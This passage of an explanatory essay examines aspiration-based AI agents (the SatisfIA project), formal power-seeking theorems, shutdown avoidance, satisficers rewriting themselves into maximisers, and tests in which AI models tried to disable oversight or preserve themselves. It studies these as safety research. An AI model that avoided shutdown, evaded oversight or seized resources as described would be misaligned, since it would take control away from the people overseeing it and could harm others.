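where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost. The agent never combines the metrics into a single score, because the set already specifies which trade-offs are acceptable.

A metric can also record whether an event happens, and its expected total is then the event's probability. An aspiration could require at least a 95 per cent chance of arriving and at most a 1 per cent chance of crashing. Similar limits on the probability of extreme temperatures would rule out the coin toss between an ice age and a greenhouse climate, which an aspiration for the average temperature allows.

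With several metrics, a state's range becomes a many-sided shape that is hard to compute. Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside it, which has d + 1 corners for d metrics, so it is a triangle for two. Each corner is the expected total of one *reference policy*. Any point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and these weights replace the relative position. If a point has weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ in an action's triangle, the agent aims for the point with the same weights in the next state's triangle. The earlier proof still works, with three weights instead of λ and 1 − λ.

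When the aspiration is a set instead of a point, the agent must fit it into triangles of different sizes. At each step it chooses one action freely, using any safety criteria the designer likes, and another in the direction of each corner. It shifts a copy of the aspiration set into each chosen action's triangle and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then looks for action probabilities that keep the mixture of copies inside the original set and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

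Suppose there is one metric, the aspiration is the interval from 4 to 6, and the freely chosen action ranges from 8 to 12. The copy of the aspiration shifted into that range runs from 8 to 10. To compensate, the agent adds an action that ranges from 0 to 3, whose copy runs from 1 to 3. The mixture stays between 4 and 6 only if the agent takes the free action with probability 3/7. If the agent shrinks both copies to half their width, they run from 8 to 9 and from 2 to 3, and it can take the free action with probability up to 1/2. Shrinking the copies therefore gives the agent more freedom now but leaves fewer acceptable totals later.

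For a given number of metrics, planning takes fairly little computation. The time to prepare an episode grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions. If the aspiration set is a triangle, or its equivalent in d dimensions, the time per decision grows no faster than the fourth power of d.

Dima and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that the number of attempts needed to find suitable reference policies grows in proportion to d. They ran 1,000 simulations for each d from 1 to 8, in random environments with ten steps and two actions per state. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, the number they would expect if each attempt pointed in a random direction.

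The paper also proposes safety criteria for longer-term effects. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. An agent that could still bring about any of eight futures has a disordering potential of 3 bits, compared with 1 bit if it could bring about only two. Avoiding states with high disordering potential is meant to limit the damage if the agent malfunctions. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The paper describes how to compute these criteria but doesn't test whether they prevent harm.

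### Aspirations in learning agents

The project began with agents that learn. Clément Dumas, an intern supervised by Heitzig, adapted two standard methods, Q-learning and the deep Q-network (DQN). In Q-learning, an agent uses experience to estimate the expected total of each action in each state. A DQN stores these estimates in a neural network.

In one simple design, the agent aims at every step for a fixed fraction λ of the way from its lowest reward estimate to its highest. The results are predictable when actions affect only the immediate reward, but harder to predict when actions also affect which state comes next. In one example, the agent reaches a valuable state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average, so its expected total is 20λ². With λ = 0.5, it gets 5 instead of 10, which is half the maximum.

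Dumas then had the agent pass on an aspiration by relative position while it was still learning the ranges, and the agent often missed its target. In one task it chose repeatedly between options with different average rewards. Its early estimates were too low, so it chose the best options to meet its aspiration and overshot. Later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode.

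Subtracting the rewards already received worked better in these experiments, although it carries no guarantee. An agent that subtracts can correct an earlier overshoot if actions with lower rewards are still available. Using relative positions requires accurate estimates of what actions are worth, whereas a maximiser only has to identify the best action. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 8, but the agent estimates 2 and 4. A maximiser still picks the better one, but an agent with an aspiration of 3 chooses each action half the time and gets 6 on average, twice what it aimed for.

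In a final version, Dumas trained the policies at the two ends of the range separately. In the repeated-choice task and a boat-racing game, both policies had settled after 100,000 steps, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, relative positions worked as well as subtraction. In a simple grid, the agent still performed poorly. Dumas suspected that one policy had learned mostly about the corner where it stayed and the other about the route to the exit, but he didn't test this. Ordinary DQN was also unstable in that grid, so the aspirations may not have caused the poor performance.

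The project switched to planning partly because of the difficulties with learning, and SatisfIA reports that planning worked much better. But the proof assumes a correct world model, and a real agent would have to learn its model. Dumas's results suggest that errors in what it learns could cause more trouble for an aspiration-based agent than for a maximiser.

### Where optimisation returns

Although the agent doesn't maximise its metric, its planning involves a good deal of optimisation. To find the range for one metric, it computes the best and worst policies from every state. With several metrics, it finds each reference policy by choosing, in every state, the action whose expected totals lie most nearly in a given direction from a target point. It then uses a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits, to make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.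 Calculating disordering potential also requires finding the policy that maximises the entropy of the future.

SatisfIA's ban does not cover any function that is "not only a function of the state or trajectory of the world". Entropy is one example, because a single trajectory has no entropy.

| Computation | What it optimises | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | The probability of the agent's own freely chosen action | Yes |
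| Range for one metric | The expected total of the metric | No |
| Reference policies for several metrics | The direction of the expected totals | Not clearly, since it judges policies only by their effects on the world |
| Disordering potential | The entropy of future trajectories | Apparently |

The exemption should not cover the range merely because an expected total depends on the policy. Expected utility depends on the policy in the same way, so the exemption would cover it too, and the ban would no longer rule out anything.

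The exemption may also be too broad. As worded, it seems to cover an agent that acts to make the future as unpredictable as possible, an outcome that disordering potential is supposed to help prevent. But SatisfIA says only that it might allow some forms of constrained entropy maximisation, so it could still exclude this one.

A better defence is that the agent computes the best policy but doesn't follow it. Under SatisfIA's definition, a maximiser must output the action its search found, whereas this agent uses the highest total only as one end of a range. Heitzig defended the search for the cheapest flight in a similar way.

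But this agent does sometimes follow the best policy. Suppose its aspiration is 5 and it has two actions, one that can lead to totals from 0 to 3 and another that can lead to totals from 7 to 12. Step 2 gives these actions aspirations of 3 and 7, and the agent takes each half the time. After the first action, it has to reach the highest total still available, so it behaves like a maximiser for the rest of the episode. After the second, it has to reach the lowest total available, so it behaves like a minimiser.

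Heitzig's team suggests avoiding this by using more moderate policies for the ends of the range. The proof needs only two policies, one of which does at least as well as the other in every state. The delivery robot could use one policy of always driving slowly, with an expected total of 4, and another of always driving fast, with an expected total of 4.5. It can then meet any aspiration between 4 and 4.5 without anyone having to search for the best policy. However, the guarantee no longer covers an aspiration of 4.8, although the robot could achieve it.

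If the aspiration is set at the maximum possible, the agent has to maximise, whatever reference policies are chosen. For example, only the best policy delivers five parcels on average, so a robot with an aspiration of 5 has to follow that policy. Whoever sets the aspiration must therefore leave some room below the maximum. An engineer could also build an aspiration-based agent into a larger system that maximises. Dima and colleagues mention that a system with an overall objective may divide its work into subtasks and give each one an aspiration.

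### Work since 2025

Other researchers have expressed similar goals as optimisation problems. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) presents a planning method that accounts for all the totals an agent might get, as well as their average. To keep the total above a threshold, the agent minimises the expected amount by which the total falls short. The paper treats reaching an exact total as a similar problem.

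Minimising the average distance from a target can lead to different behaviour from pursuing an aspiration. Suppose two actions give totals of exactly 2 and 10, and the target is 5. An agent that minimises its average distance from 5 always takes the action worth 2, because it misses by 3 instead of 5. An aspiration-based agent mixes the two actions so that its totals average 5, but it misses by 3.75 on average. For a weekly shopping trip, the mixture may be better because surpluses and shortages cancel out over time. For a single decision about the climate, a smaller miss is probably preferable. But an agent that minimises its expected miss has the same problem as a satisficer that maximises its chance of success, because it has a reason to do more as long as any risk of missing remains.

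Heitzig's recent work with Potham departs from the project's first hypothesis, because their robot softly maximises human power, which is a function of the state of the world. The work keeps some of the other hypotheses. The robot still plans with a given world model, and its metric counts the goals people could reach, whether or not those goals are good. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, each goal is a set of acceptable states, much like an aspiration, but it belongs to a person instead of the robot.

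One could also try to give the robot an aspiration for human power, such as keeping it above a minimum, alongside one for an ordinary task. The robot then wouldn't need to maximise either. The existing algorithm can't do this directly, because it requires a metric whose change at each step is fixed in advance. Under Heitzig and Potham's definition, a person's power today depends partly on what the robot will do later, which is what the algorithm is supposed to work out.

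## Would a powerful agent be safe if it did not maximise?

One reader of Heitzig's agenda called maximisation a "red herring". In this reader's view, the core problem is a highly competent agent with goals that differ from ours, because people who want something else will suffer whether or not the agent aims for a maximum.

The reader relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Money and continued operation would help an agent cure a disease or win at chess, so agents with very different goals may all try to secure them. The reader claimed that this holds for every kind of goal.

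Heitzig replied that there is no reason to assume only one problem exists. He regards mismatched goals as unavoidable, because the people an AI system affects want different things and its goals can't match all of theirs. He agreed that powerful agents are dangerous in themselves, but he thinks the most frightening ones are powerful, competent *and* optimising.

The two then came closer to agreement. The reader accepted that not maximising makes an agent more likely to be safe, and attributed more of the danger to unbounded goals. An agent told to make one billion paperclips would be much less dangerous than one told to make as many as possible, since it might just improve the paperclip business. But it might also eliminate humanity to maximise its chance of reaching a billion.

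Heitzig argues that an aspiration should include a probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that the agent doesn't end up maximising its chance of success.

How far below the maximum the required probability must be depends on what harmless plans can achieve. Suppose that running a factory as normal produces the billion paperclips with probability 0.9, and seizing the world's steel does so with probability 0.999. If the required probability is exactly 0.95, the agent has to seize the steel about half the time. If it is 0.8, the agent can run the factory eight times in nine and otherwise do nothing, but it could also seize the steel about four times in five. The lower target makes the harmful plan unnecessary, but something else has to rule it out.

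### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Heitzig also said he had yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximising agent would be just as likely as a maximiser to seek power. There are formal arguments that maximisers tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for each final state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can reach only one final state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power.

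Turner and colleagues argue by swapping rewards between outcomes. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a maximiser usually goes right. They prove similar results for finite Markov decision processes with suitable symmetries, and conclude that agents maximising long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent can't reach any other state.

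"Most reward functions" here means most of the permutations, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of them than others. Their theorems cover only optimal policies, and they do not yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. Take any decision rule with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a utility function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in the set A. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

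if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Suppose there are n such permutations, and they never turn two parameters that favour A into the same parameter. Then, among the permuted versions of any θ, each one that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B, so at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is the two fruits, and n is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency holds for maximisers, softmax agents, satisficers, quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, and any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. It even holds for agents that minimise utility. The proof requires that the larger set contain n copies of the smaller one and that the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged.

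The table shows how often three agents choose death in the Pac-Man example. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Reward for death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

The averages agree because these rules depend only on the rewards. Over all the permutations, death, cherry and apple therefore each come up a third of the time. By this count, the satisficer stays alive as often as the maximiser, which is close to the formal argument that Heitzig had not seen.

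But an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also has an average of ⅓. So the result shows that an agent able to reach any outcome will often end up with one that requires staying alive, because there are more of those. It doesn't measure how strongly the agent pursues power. Turner and Tadepalli compare this kind of random choice to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which takes more skill than turning the steering wheel at random.

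That supports the reader who blamed competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard deep Q-network never learns to leave the first room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli consider, so switching between them can't redirect it to other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve.

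Avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man is still far from disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI as an existential threat needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes one.

### Do aspiration-based agents meet the assumptions?

Giving an agent an aspiration is not enough to exempt it from the theorem, because its choice still depends only on the rewards. Suppose the Pac-Man player has an aspiration of 5 and always takes the outcome worth 5. Death is worth 5 in two of the six assignments, so the agent chooses death a third of the time, as the other agents do.

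SatisfIA's agents also use safety criteria, which can depend on other effects of an action. For example, if death is treated as shutdown, an agent could accept shutdown as often as its aspiration allows. When shutdown is worth 5, this agent always shuts down. When shutdown is worth 10 or 0, it can toss a coin between shutdown and the fruit at the other end of the scale, which also gives 5 on average. Over the six assignments, it shuts down two thirds of the time, and it never chooses fruit more often than shutdown. This agent isn't retargetable from shutdown to fruit, because its criterion treats shutdown differently whatever the rewards are.

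A maximiser could use the same criterion only to break ties, and there are none here. An agent with an aspiration of 10 would have no freedom either. With a lower aspiration, the result depends on the designer's criterion. SatisfIA's disordering potential would probably favour shutdown too, since an agent that is switched off can do little to make the future unpredictable.

A quantiliser can avoid the theorem's conclusion in a similar way if its base distribution isn't uniform. Suppose people in the agent's position would accept shutdown 98 per cent of the time and avoid it in each of two ways 1 per cent of the time. With q = 0.5, the quantiliser at most doubles the chance of avoiding shutdown, from 2 to 4 per cent, whatever its utility function.

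### Agents guided by rules of thumb

Some agents may have no single goal. Their behaviour could come from many rules of thumb learned in training, which compete with one another and apply only in certain situations. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives two reasons why such an agent might still seek power.

First, they expect highly capable agents to learn to plan, because planning is useful for so many tasks. Agents can learn this even without a built-in planner, as the Sokoban network did on a small scale. An agent that can plan can work out that power would help it.

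Second, training selects useful rules of thumb, and seeking power may be one of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, perhaps because they have learned that power over others helps them get what they want.

The second reason is weaker than the first because it relies on the theorem that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, and an optimal policy may include steps that an agent never tried in training. An agent can hardly practise taking over the world, so the habits it learned from collecting resources would have to carry over to a much larger case.

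Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite tests in which existing AI models tried to disable oversight or preserve themselves. Researchers haven't established that language models maximise anything, so these tests suggest that maximising may not be necessary for such behaviour. However, the tests are hard to interpret because the reasoning a model writes out may not match its internal computations.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also concede that agents may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking if they are not coherent maximisers or if they have closed-ended goals, which helps both sides of the original exchange. "Have fun tonight" is a closed-ended goal, while "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space. They add that nobody has yet confirmed the effect in complex environments.

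### Building or becoming a maximiser

An agent that doesn't maximise might still create one that does. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a satisficer that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, which it reaches once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. If it can rewrite its own program, it can reach this level by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as a satisficer. Becoming one is easier than doing the task as a satisficer if the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

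One commenter objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. Another commenter gave the example of a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips that enters a game show beginning with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns them down, it gets 10. Once it has won, the satisficer will accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, so its expected total is 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser before the toss.

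The agent wouldn't need to rewrite itself if it could commit to a whole plan in advance. But the threshold of 9 is the highest expected total available, so only the maximiser's plan reaches it. An agent using SatisfIA's algorithm with an aspiration of 8.7 would aim for 9.4 after winning the toss, so it would refuse the 9 paperclips with probability 0.4. It would meet its goal without maximising or changing its program.

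A target with an upper limit seems to remove the incentive to become a maximiser. One commenter suggested an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, which would avoid becoming a paperclip maximiser because a maximiser would make too many. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was now about words. An agent that accepts any plan within the limits need not search for a maximum, but its utility function would look the same.

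If the limit applies only to the average, the agent can still gamble between extremes, just as the climate aspiration allowed a coin toss between them. To make ten paperclips on average, it could build a machine that makes 1,000 with probability 0.01 and none otherwise. Even if the designer also limits the probability of extreme totals, the agent might build a helper that maximises the chance of staying within the limits.

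Another commenter thought the main danger was a helper of this kind, which might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal. SatisfIA treats a rule against such delegation as out of scope for now, and Armstrong thinks a ban on creating or becoming a maximiser would be very tricky to program. A ban on every kind of maximising might prevent the agent from buying steel from a firm that maximises profit, while a ban on paperclip maximisers alone would still allow a helper that maximises something closely related.

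### Competing with maximisers

An agent that doesn't maximise might also be too weak to matter. One of Heitzig's readers asked whether a paperclip maximiser that pauses for one second every hundred would count as a non-optimiser, and warned that making an AI very weak would not solve the problem. Heitzig answered that an agent that doesn't maximise need not be weak. He also argued that an agent that maximises a flawed proxy tends to do badly on what people actually value, so it may be less useful than one that doesn't maximise.

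Heitzig is right that an agent can be excellent at planning and still have a moderate goal. The pausing agent, by contrast, does slightly less but still chooses its actions by maximising. Competition is a harder problem, since what counts as enough may depend on what rivals do. Suppose two firms start with equal capital. One uses an agent with an aspiration of 5 per cent growth a year, while the other's agent achieves the maximum possible, 10 per cent. The first agent meets its goal every year, but its firm has only 28 per cent of their combined capital after 20 years and 9 per cent after 50. If its aspiration were to keep half the total, it would have to maximise too, because it would need to grow by 10 per cent a year.

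Heitzig's point about proxies doesn't help the first firm much. The second firm may keep the capital even if its pursuit of growth harms its customers or neighbours.

His agenda includes plans to address this problem by studying mixed populations of optimising and non-optimising agents and designing strategies for non-optimisers to jointly punish optimisers. If punishment reduced the second firm's annual growth by five percentage points, maximising would no longer give it an advantage. But the punishers would have to recognise a maximiser, which is difficult if they can observe only its behaviour, and they would need enough power to impose the punishment.

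An agent would also need power to follow Heitzig's third law, which requires it to prevent others from breaking the first two. The first law forbids an agent to become as powerful as possible, but an agent could obey it and still acquire enough power to dominate everyone else.

Heitzig therefore considers avoiding optimisation necessary but not sufficient, and he also wants to limit the power of every agent, human or artificial. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to include humans, which is that a few people in control of a highly capable and obedient AI system could use it to dominate everyone else. Those people could do this without asking the system to maximise anything, for example by giving it the aspiration of keeping them in office with 95 per cent probability.
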